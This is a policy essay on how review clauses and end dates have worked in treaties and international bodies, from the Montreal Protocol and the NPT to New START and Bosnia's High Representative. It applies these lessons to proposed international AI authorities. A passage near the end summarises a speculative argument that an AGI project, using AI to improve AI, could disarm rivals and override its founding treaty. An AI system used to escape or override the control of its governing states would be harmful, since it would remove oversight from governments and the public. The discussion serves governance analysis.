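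The convention originally contained a much more powerful review. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, members were to hold a conference on the whole mining system. If they could not agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt changes that would eventually bind all members, including those that had voted against them. The United States and other industrial countries objected to this and other parts of the mining rules. In 1994 governments removed the review to persuade more countries to join.

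The same dispute is likely whenever founders want a review with real consequences. A country that expects to be in the minority has good reason to refuse a review that could change its obligations without its consent. It can safely accept a review that only leads to recommendations, which is probably why treaties contain so many of them.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a scheduled review that led to stricter rules. Governments adopted it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone. The original treaty required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, though many scientists already thought this was too little.

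Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to assess their limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they must bring together panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Governments then decide whether to change the limits.

They did so almost at once:

| Year | Rule for the main CFCs in richer countries |
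|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve their use by the end of the century |
| 1990 | End their use by 2000 |
| 1992 | End their use by 1996, with a few exemptions |

Developing countries had until 2010. The parties also added other harmful chemicals to the treaty, and the ozone layer is now recovering. In their 2022 assessment, the scientists expected it to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

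The treaty has an unusually easy way to act on a review. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a decision called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can decide. The new limit binds every party about six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

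The stricter rules had other causes besides the scientific assessments. A separate group of scientists had already reported in 1988 that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and some expected to profit from selling them. In 1990 governments created a fund to help developing countries with the cost of complying. Governments would probably have tightened the rules even without Article 6, but perhaps more slowly, since they would first have had to agree to reopen the treaty.

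The parties also had a much easier question to answer than most questions about international bodies. Scientists can measure the ozone layer and estimate how different limits will affect it, while the members of the UN working group could not agree on what counts as duplication.

### Sunset reviews in Texas

American states have tried combining reviews with end dates. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, and roughly three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Under a typical law, legislators would review each state agency's work shortly before its end date.

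By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed their sunset laws or stopped using them. The reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and led to few agency closures. Many states began with small occupational licensing boards, such as those for barbers, because these seemed easy to examine. Closing such a board saved very little money, and Colorado's first round of reviews cost far more than the budgets of the few boards that legislators abolished.

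The politics were also lopsided. Members of a licensed occupation often want to keep their board because it can limit competition, and they came to the hearings to defend it. Customers who might have paid slightly less without the board had little reason to attend. An end date requires an agency's supporters to win a vote, but that is not hard if nobody else takes an interest.

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. About 130 agencies have an end date, usually twelve years after their last review, so the state examines around twenty in each two-year legislative cycle. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, runs the process.

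An agency first submits a report on its own work and problems. The commission's own staff then spend several months studying the agency and interviewing people who deal with it. They publish their recommendations, the commission holds a public hearing, and its members vote on what to propose. The legislature then has to pass a law to continue the agency, usually with changes. Otherwise, the agency has up to a year to close.

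Since 1977 Texas has abolished about forty agencies outright and about fifty more whose work it transferred elsewhere. Most agencies survive their review, but often with different rules. The commission reports that legislators have adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations in recent decades. That figure may overstate its influence, because most of its members are legislators, who can drop unpopular ideas before recommending anything. Still, an agency continues only if legislators pass a bill, and that bill can include reforms they might never find time to consider separately.

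Texas has some advantages over the states that gave up scheduled reviews. Its legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so legislators have few other opportunities to examine an agency closely. The state also has a permanent staff for the reviews and spreads them over twelve years.

The end date also lets politicians block an agency's renewal to get something else they want, much as members of the Security Council can. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without passing a law to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Nobody seriously wanted to stop licensing doctors, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had held back a bill to extend the board and several other agencies. He wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor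 called the session, and legislators extended the board.

### What makes a review matter

These cases suggest that a review is more likely to change something if someone independent conducts it, members cannot easily postpone its deadline, and members must then make a decision.

| Review | Independent reviewer | Deadline | Did a decision have to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, 1955 | No | Yes, for a vote on holding a conference | No decision on the Charter itself |
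| UN mandates, 2006 | No | Weak | No |
| Seabed Authority | Yes, in 2015–17 | Every five years, but members delayed | No |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | At least every four years | Parties had to assess the limits but could keep them |
| Texas agencies | Partly | Usually every twelve years | Yes, or the agency closed |

An independent reviewer matters because people are poor judges of their own work and of programmes they sponsored. But independence is not enough. The Seabed Authority's consultants were outsiders, but its members could choose which proposals to adopt and mostly chose changes to procedure.

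A deadline helps only if postponing the review has consequences. A binding treaty required the International Seabed Authority to review the seabed system every five years, but no member lost anything when the Authority went two decades without a full review. In Texas, an agency closes if legislators miss the deadline, so they even return for a special session to prevent that.

Getting a decision is harder without an end date. Members can promise to vote on a review's findings, but they can still vote to postpone, as they did with the UN Charter. They can also fail to agree, as they often have at the five-yearly conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem because its members agreed on their goal and could easily change its limits. Members who disagree about a body's purpose may need more pressure than a review can provide.

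Five cases are too few to establish how much each of these features contributes. Montreal and Texas also differ from the UN in other ways. For example, a state legislature can change an agency by majority vote, and the agency cannot leave Texas.

A procedure can force a decision without threatening to close the whole body. In the late 1980s the United States Congress wanted to close unnecessary military bases, but each base had members of Congress who would fight for it. From 1990 an independent commission drew up a single list of bases to close. Once the president approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of them within a set time. Congress never did, and the United States closed around a hundred major bases.

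An international body could use the same default, so that a reviewer's recommendations would take effect unless a majority of members rejected them. The body would continue either way, and no government could save its favourite programme by refusing to agree. But members would have to give outsiders much more power than UN members have been willing to give. Nicaragua voted against Resolution 80/251 partly because it thought the text gave the secretariat too much freedom in evaluating existing mandates, although only member states can decide to end one.

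## What happened to powerful authorities and treaties with a final date?

Most bodies that have faced a renewal vote could observe, investigate or advise, but could not give orders to powerful governments. States have rarely put an end date on anything stronger. The exceptions include the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive could bind governments and companies, and two treaties that restricted nuclear weapons.

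### The Coal and Steel Community

The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members who could not take instructions from any government. It could tax coal and steel producers, fine companies that broke the competition rules and, if the governments agreed that there was a crisis, limit how much steel each company produced. The European Commission took over these powers in 1967 and limited steel companies' production from 1980 to 1988, when Europe could make far more steel than it could sell.

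Article 97 set the treaty's term at fifty years and provided no procedure for renewal. Extending the treaty would have required an amendment ratified by every member, so any one member could have let it expire by refusing to ratify.

In the early 1990s, about a decade before the coal and steel treaty expired, the governments compared several options and chose to move coal and steel gradually under the European Community treaty, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. The European Community already regulated most of the economy and had the same member states. The Commission stopped charging the levy on producers in 1998, four years before the expiry.

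Even so, the last steps were untidy. The Coal and Steel Community had about €1.6 billion left, which the governments wanted to spend on research for the two industries. They put this plan in a protocol to the Treaty of Nice, but Irish voters rejected that treaty in 2001, and it took effect only in February 2003. The governments therefore adopted a separate decision letting the Commission manage the money in the meantime. The EU's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2002) settled what would happen to the Community's agreements with other countries only on 19 July 2002, four days before the Community expired.

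Much of the organisation outlived its treaty. Agence Europe's *Göke Frerichs welcomes continuation of ECSC's Consultative Committee* (2002) reports that a committee of producers, workers and consumers that had advised the High Authority continued inside the European Economic and Social Committee. The High Authority had long since become part of the Commission. But the levy and the special power to set steel quotas disappeared, because the European Community's treaty contained neither. Coal and steel companies then had to follow much the same rules as other companies.

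The European Coal and Steel Community is the best example of a strong international authority ending on schedule, but it was an easy case. By 2002 coal and steel employed far fewer Europeans than in 1952, and no government feared that a neighbour would use its steel mills to prepare for war. The end date also did little to limit the power of European institutions. The same six governments had founded the European Economic Community in 1957 under a treaty with no end date, and by 2002 most of the authority they shared came from that treaty.

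### Intelsat's interim rules

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with rules that its members had promised to replace. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in rockets and satellites, and Congress had created a private company, COMSAT, to develop the business. European governments wanted to take part, but they expected to have their own satellite industries before long and did not want permanent rules set while they were weak. Koremenos's theory predicts a limited term in this situation.

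The two sides agreed on temporary rules, which took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had votes in proportion to its investment, and COMSAT began with 61%. Countries that joined later could take up to 17% of the total, which would reduce existing members' shares proportionally, so COMSAT's share could never fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

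COMSAT had a majority by itself on ordinary questions. Important decisions, such as the choice of satellites, needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans had to persuade a few partners, who could not pass anything without them. COMSAT also managed the system from day to day.

Article IX set a timetable for replacing these interim rules. The governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States then had to call a conference, and the members were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970. But the interim rules had no end date and would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them.

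This default favoured the United States, which could keep its majority by failing to agree. The United States could also block the new rules, because they needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the investment. It still negotiated. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* includes an American paper on the permanent arrangements from October 1967, more than a year before the committee's deadline. The conference ran from 1969 to 1971. COMSAT's history of its first ten years records that 54 nations had approved the result by the end of 1972. It took effect in February 1973, three years late.

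| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT's share of the votes | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | Based on its use of the system, at most 40% |
| Could COMSAT block an important decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Who managed the system | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a six-year transition |

Under the permanent rules, a decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes, and COMSAT could still block this if it held 40%. But a decision could also pass if all but three members of the governing board supported it, whatever their shares, and COMSAT needed three allies to block that. As other countries used the satellites more, COMSAT's share fell further, to around a quarter in the 1980s.

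The United States gave up control of Intelsat that it could legally have kept, partly because it needed other governments' cooperation. A satellite link between New York and Paris needs a ground station in France, and the French government decided who could build one. European governments were also developing their own satellites and could have set up rival systems. The promise to renegotiate gave them a date by which to press their demands, but their leverage came mostly from being customers the Americans needed. The United States also gave up less than it might seem, since it had wanted a single global system and got one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) takes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

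### The Non-Proliferation Treaty becomes permanent

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may have nuclear weapons for now, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them, and in return may receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and other countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever before seeing how the treaty worked. As a compromise, Article X required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of all members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of periods.

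No government could veto this decision, and ending the treaty at once was not among the choices. The text set no default if no option won a majority. Some lawyers thought the treaty would then lapse, while others thought it would continue until a majority reached a decision.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear states wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other developing countries preferred a series of 25-year periods, so that the nuclear states would have to account for their progress on disarmament before each renewal. The treaty then had 178 members, so a majority was 90. Canada collected signatures from more than 100 governments in favour of indefinite extension, enough to have won a vote.

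The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid one. A majority could make the treaty permanent for everyone, but any member could still leave with three months' notice, and a bitter minority might have done so. Dhanapala negotiated a package that the conference adopted on 11 May without a vote. The non-nuclear states received four main promises:

- Governments would finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996.
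- They would start negotiating a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and finish early.
- Members would hold a stronger review every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before it.
- The nuclear states would support efforts to create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Arab governments had asked for this because Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty.

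China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in May 1995. In June, France announced that it would resume its own tests in the Pacific. Neither country broke the letter of the agreement that accompanied the extension, which only asked for "utmost restraint" until the test ban was ready, and both signed the ban in 1996. The ban still has not taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Formal talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons have never got going, and the Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear weapons.

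The record of the review conferences gives less clear support than one might expect to the view that the non-nuclear states gave away their leverage in 1995 and that the nuclear states stopped listening to them.

| Review conference | Did members agree on a final document? | What they promised, or why they failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | General support for the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Slow progress on disarmament |
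| 1985 | Yes | Recorded disagreement over a test ban in the text |
| 1990 | No | The test ban |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disarmament, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | A conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to passages on a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied |

Before 1995, when the non-nuclear states had yet to decide on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, two of its four review conferences failed. Three of the five held from 2000 to 2022 failed. The difference is too small to attribute to the removal of the end date, and the disputes of 2015 and 2022 had other causes. The nuclear states also made some of their most detailed promises in 2000, after the treaty had become permanent.

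But they kept few of those promises, and the loss of leverage may matter more here. With a vote on extension every 25 years, other governments could have asked around 2020 what had happened to the promises of 1995 before agreeing to continue. The United States and Russia did dismantle thousands of warheads after 1995, but they did so mainly because the Cold War was over, and under agreements they negotiated with each other.

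The threat to let the treaty lapse would probably have been weaker in 2020 than in 1995, when the treaty's future was uncertain and the nuclear states badly wanted to settle it. Most non-nuclear states want the treaty for their own safety, because it stops their neighbours from building bombs. Egypt might have wanted to punish the nuclear states for failing to deliver the Middle East zone, but it would not have wanted Iran or Saudi Arabia free of their commitments, and the nuclear states would have known this.

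Non-nuclear states still have other ways to apply pressure. Some, including Brazil and Egypt, have refused the more intrusive inspections that the nuclear states want everyone to accept. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear states have refused to join. Any member can also leave, as North Korea announced it would in 2003. Threatening to leave is drastic, and it mostly gives leverage to governments that might want a bomb.

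The next review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, almost three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired.

### New START runs out

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles or assigned to bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and required regular exchanges of data. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The two presidents could agree to extend it once, by up to five years. Anything beyond that would need a new agreement.

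The United States and Russia extended New START two days before it was due to expire. Donald Trump's first administration had wanted to include China and cover more kinds of weapon, but Joe Biden, who took office on 20 January 2021, accepted the full five-year extension without conditions. The treaty could not be extended again beyond 5 February 2026, and either government could prevent a successor by not agreeing to one.

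The treaty had weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, although it promised to stay within the limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. The treaty's expiry in 2026 therefore mainly ended the legal limits.

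In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it a bad deal and said experts should work on a new and better one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Russia can change this policy at any time, and the policy does not provide for inspections.

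Nuclear treaties between the two countries had expired before with less alarm. A 1972 agreement on missile launchers expired in October 1977, and each side said it would keep observing it while they negotiated the next one. START I, a larger treaty from 1991, expired in December 2009. Inspections stopped for over a year, but the two presidents promised to act in the treaty's spirit, and their negotiators finished New START four months after the expiry. Both times, work on a replacement was already well advanced. In 2026 there was an offer of restraint much like the one in 1977, but no serious negotiations on a replacement were under way.

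A permanent treaty might not have survived either. The United States left two nuclear treaties of unlimited duration, one on missile defence in 2002 and one on medium-range missiles in 2019. New START itself allowed either side to withdraw with three months' notice, and Russia stopped complying with much of it while it was still in force. The advantage of an open-ended treaty is that a government that wanted to be free of the limits would have had to announce that it was leaving and explain why, which the end date made unnecessary.

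### Bosnia's High Representative

The High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina has more direct power over a country than almost any other international official, and the post has no end date. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created the post to oversee the civilian side of the peace. It left most powers of government to two regions, a Bosniak and Croat federation and the Serb-dominated Republika Srpska.

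Local leaders obstructed much of the agreement. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that supports the agreement, gave the High Representative what became known as the Bonn Powers. The High Representative can impose or annul laws and dismiss elected officials. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who then held the post, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day.

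In June 2006 the PIC Steering Board told the office to prepare to close on 30 June 2007, but planned to "review and confirm" the closure in early 2007. The office would therefore stay open unless the board made a second decision to close it. In February 2007 the board decided not to confirm the closure and aimed for June 2008 instead.

In February 2008 the Steering Board stopped setting closing dates for the Office of the High Representative (OHR) and decided that it would close once Bosnia had met five objectives and two conditions, known as the "5+2" programme. The objectives include dividing state property between the levels of government, settling who owns military property, and strengthening the rule of law. One condition was an agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia signed that June. The other is that the Steering Board itself judges the situation positively. The High Representative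 said, "Rather than a time driven process we are now focusing on policy objectives" (OHR 2008, the office's own record).

A list of conditions is more sensible than a date in one respect, because the office should not close while Bosnia still needs it. But the Board decides whether Bosnia has met the last condition, so Bosnia could complete all the reforms and still depend on the Board's opinion. Local politicians who rely on the High Representative to restrain their rivals also have a reason to leave a reform undone, since that keeps the office open. Bosnian Serb leaders want it closed, but they claim that state property belongs to the regions and have resisted the national law that would help to close it. Serbia's delegate told the Security Council in May 2026 that politicians have less reason to compromise while they can count on outsiders to settle their disputes, according to the United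 Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says* (2026).

In July 2021 Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution that would have supported the new High Representative, the German politician Christian Schmidt, for one year and then closed the office. Only they voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained, according to Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). As with the mission in Kosovo, the office's supporters did not need to pass a resolution to keep it open. The European Union's military force in Bosnia is in a weaker position because it needs the Council's authorisation every year, which any permanent member can veto.

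Christian Schmidt, the High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina, resigned on 11 May 2026. His office called the resignation a personal decision and acknowledged that Bosnia still had "critical reforms" to carry out (OHR, *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026). A diplomat told Reuters that Schmidt was leaving under American pressure, according to Daily Sabah's *International envoy for Bosnia quits under reported US pressure*.

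N1's *US at UN* (2026) reports that the American representative, Tammy Bruce, told the Security Council the next day that the office "was never intended to be permanent" and that Schmidt's successor should have far fewer responsibilities. Russia demanded that the office close immediately. China said that the post and its powers were special arrangements for a special period. Most other members were expected to support the office, and some were expected to insist on the 5+2 conditions.

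The Steering Board then failed to agree on a new High Representative. It appointed Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting head from 1 July and set itself a deadline of 14 July, according to the PIC Steering Board's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026). *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (Mavrak, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, while European governments wanted the French diplomat René Troccaz, whom they expected to represent the European Union's interests better. Crishock remained acting head after the deadline passed.

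By October the post had been without a permanent holder for three months, the first such vacancy since the war. Šajinović (2026), in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, argued that a new High Representative would have little real power without the joint support of the United States and Europe. The British peer Christopher Geidt proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). This would revive the 2006 idea, and it would work better this time only if closure no longer needed the Board's confirmation.

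On 2 December Crishock was still acting head. After a two-day Steering Board meeting, Crishock again urged Bosnia's parliament to pass the state property law and called the new term after the October elections a chance to make progress on the 5+2 programme, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026). Nearly nineteen years after the Board replaced the office's closing date with conditions, the office still has its full legal powers, but the governments behind it no longer agree on how to use them.

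### Why some ended well

| Arrangement | What the clause required | Who could block a new arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | End after fifty years | Any member | Ended in 2002, with most of its work moved to the European Community |
| Intelsat's interim rules | Negotiate permanent rules, with a target of 1970 | The United States, or a large group of others | New rules in 1973 |
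| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A majority decision after 25 years | No single member | Permanent from 1995 |
| New START | End after ten years, with one extension of up to five | Either country | Ended in 2026 with no successor |
| High Representative | Close when conditions are met | The Steering Board | Still open in December 2026 |

Long notice was not enough to keep New START's work going. Its governments had known the final date for five years, longer than Intelsat's members had between their first deadline and their new rules. New START had no other body to take over its work, whereas the Coal and Steel Community had the European Community, which already existed, had its own staff and courts, and was not about to expire. Intelsat's members had to write new rules, but the organisation and its satellites kept working while they argued.

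The consequences of failing to agree also differed. If Intelsat had broken up, both sides would have lost a profitable network, so they stayed even through a three-year delay. American and Russian leaders were less sure they would be worse off without New START. Some American officials thought the limits constrained the United States while China built more weapons, and Russia had already stopped the inspections. An end date can push governments to negotiate, but by 2026 neither of these two was willing to concede much for a new agreement.

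Majority voting helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If each nuclear state had held a veto in 1995, as in the Security Council, any of them could have refused the package and left the treaty in legal doubt. A unanimity rule would have given every unhappy non-nuclear state the same power. Once a majority was in sight, the remaining governments had good reason to accept the promises they could get, and they could not hold out for enforceable ones.

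These arrangements differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain their fates. The Coal and Steel Community joined friendly democracies, whereas New START joined two rivals on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, and better drafting would not have changed that. The High Representative's office in Bosnia has never closed, but that does not by itself make it the failure of the group. The country has not gone back to war, though nobody can say how much of that is due to the High Representative.

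A gap was also much more dangerous in some cases than in others. Ordinary European law applied the day after the special rules for steel expired. But once New START expired, each country could legally move warheads from storage onto its existing missiles, and the other no longer had the right to count them on site.

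## Should an international AI authority expire unless its members renew it?

No international body can yet order a company or government to stop training an AI model, and no group of governments jointly builds the most advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a global dialogue in which governments can look for common ground, but neither can issue binding rules (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

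In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). On 23 November Guterres asked UN members to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

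LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new institutions. But Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that people have paid little attention to how an agreement to limit AI should end, because they naturally began with the restrictions.

### An interim project to build AI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

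The United States would found the project with eight other countries: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first four already share intelligence with the United States, and the others are essential to the supply chain for AI chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train any model elsewhere with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps counted to measure the size of a training run.

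MacAskill's proposed treaty is explicitly interim. Members would make "definitive arrangements" no more than five years after AGI was developed, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, for example, they would have only two years. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived.

MacAskill does not specify what happens if the members miss this deadline. The interim rules might continue until the members replaced them, as Intelsat's did. Or the members' authority might lapse, since they had agreed to it only for a limited time. The general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, favours continuation, because a treaty ends either under its own provisions or when all the parties consent, and MacAskill's draft has no provision that plainly ends it. Governments could still argue about this at a critical time.

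The draft is unfinished, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. In a footnote, Forethought says he has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

### An open-ended agreement to restrain AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty to prevent this. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. It would also restrict some research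 and require inspections of large groups of AI chips. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus.

This agreement would have "unlimited duration". A government could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula from arms-control treaties. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if it broke the agreement's main prohibition by trying to build superintelligence.

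Every three years, the council would invite all the parties to a conference to review how the agreement was working, but the agreement would continue whatever the conference concluded. Changing the main articles would require consensus on the council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place against the wishes of everyone else. Scher and colleagues regard this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules.

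They suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse. This could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

A related draft, a model treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be even harder to change. Under *Article XIV*, every party would have to accept an amendment to the main text. If the treaty's council recommended the amendment, parties that did not respond within 90 days would be counted as accepting it, but one objection would still defeat it.

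### A five-year limit

Finke proposes the clearest end date. For five years, the NATO countries and China would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI model, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke starts from a five-year term, so the agreement would presumably lapse if they could not agree on an extension either.

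| | MacAskill's project | MIRI's agreement | Finke's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build AGI | Prevent superintelligence | Limit training until it is safer |
| Planned length | Interim, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to withdraw | Not specified | Twelve months | Four months |
| If members agree on nothing | Not specified | The agreement continues | The agreement presumably lapses |

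The notice periods differ because the proposals address different risks. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and notes that the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre so far is about four months. With four months' notice, members could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's researchers worry more about what the departing country would build, so they want a year's notice to allow time to remove its equipment.

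Finke sees a great advantage in a fixed date because everyone can tell when it has arrived, but also a great weakness because it may have nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Finke therefore regards a fixed term mainly as a way to keep limits in place while people work out something better.

### What an end date could protect against

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Its governing board would decide what the AI should obey. If the AI helped to design better AI, the project might soon have abilities far beyond those of any country, and could disarm rivals or persuade them to comply. The argument is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges, and depends on very fast progress concentrated in one place. If the argument is right, the founding rules could become permanent, an extreme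 case of lock-in.

This is Forethought's reason for wanting a time-limited arrangement. But an end date restrains a project only while its members can enforce it. A project able to disarm armies could ignore the treaty's expiry. MacAskill's deadline could fall as late as five years after AGI, when this danger might already be greatest. To be able to refuse renewal, members would need to vote before the project deployed AGI and have physical control over its computers as well as a legal right to close it.

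An authority that only restrains AI could also abuse its power. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, governments would bring AI chips into monitored centres and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse these powers. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. If their view of superintelligence is right, this is a good argument for restraint, but it does not show that the restraint should have no end date. A renewable agreement would give the same protection while it lasted.

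Another reason for expiry is that the founders cannot know how AI will develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a system that would have needed about 240 times as much computing at the start. A computing limit that was strict when governments agreed to it could therefore soon permit the systems it was meant to prevent.

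An open-ended agreement can deal with technical progress that makes its thresholds outdated. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could update the thresholds, subject to a veto by council members, and the research restrictions are meant to slow that progress. A mistake about who should govern is harder to correct. MacAskill's draft fixes most vote shares at the start and leaves China out of the founding group. If China became the leading developer of AI, the United States and its allies might have to renegotiate the whole agreement, and the members who benefited from the old shares would have reason to delay.

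An end date may also make an agreement easier to reach. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* says that the United States promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms. The eight smaller founders of an AGI project might likewise accept a weak position if they expected to renegotiate it. This would fit Koremenos's finding that states use limited terms more often when they are uncertain about the future.

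European governments gained leverage during Intelsat's interim period because they were developing their own satellites. Members of MacAskill's project might not gain leverage this way, because they would have agreed not to train rival AI systems above the threshold without the project's permission. The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but this threat might matter less once the project had the chips it needed. Countries that expect to become weaker should therefore secure a good voting rule at the founding rather than rely on getting a better bargain later.

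A right to withdraw is another way to reassure hesitant governments. Finke expects states to want a plausible exit because their views of AI may change quickly. One state can withdraw without ending the agreement for the others. Under MIRI's terms, however, a departing state would have to surrender so much that its government might not feel free to leave.

### How an end date could do harm

A lapse could restart the race the authority was created to stop, and governments could start preparing before the end date. Suppose a large data centre takes a year to build and the members vote one month before their agreement expires. A government that waits for the vote before building will be ready eleven months after the agreement expires, while a rival that started a year before expiry will be ready on the day it expires. Finke assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so an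 eleven-month delay could erase that lead.

Both governments would therefore have a reason to build early, even if both preferred renewal. Each could also see the other's construction as a sign that it expected the agreement to lapse. Members could extend the rules to cover such preparations, but Finke points out that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. MIRI's agreement would leave existing chips in place for permitted uses, so its members could already have much of what they needed. Scher and colleagues admit that this would let a state that broke the agreement move quickly.

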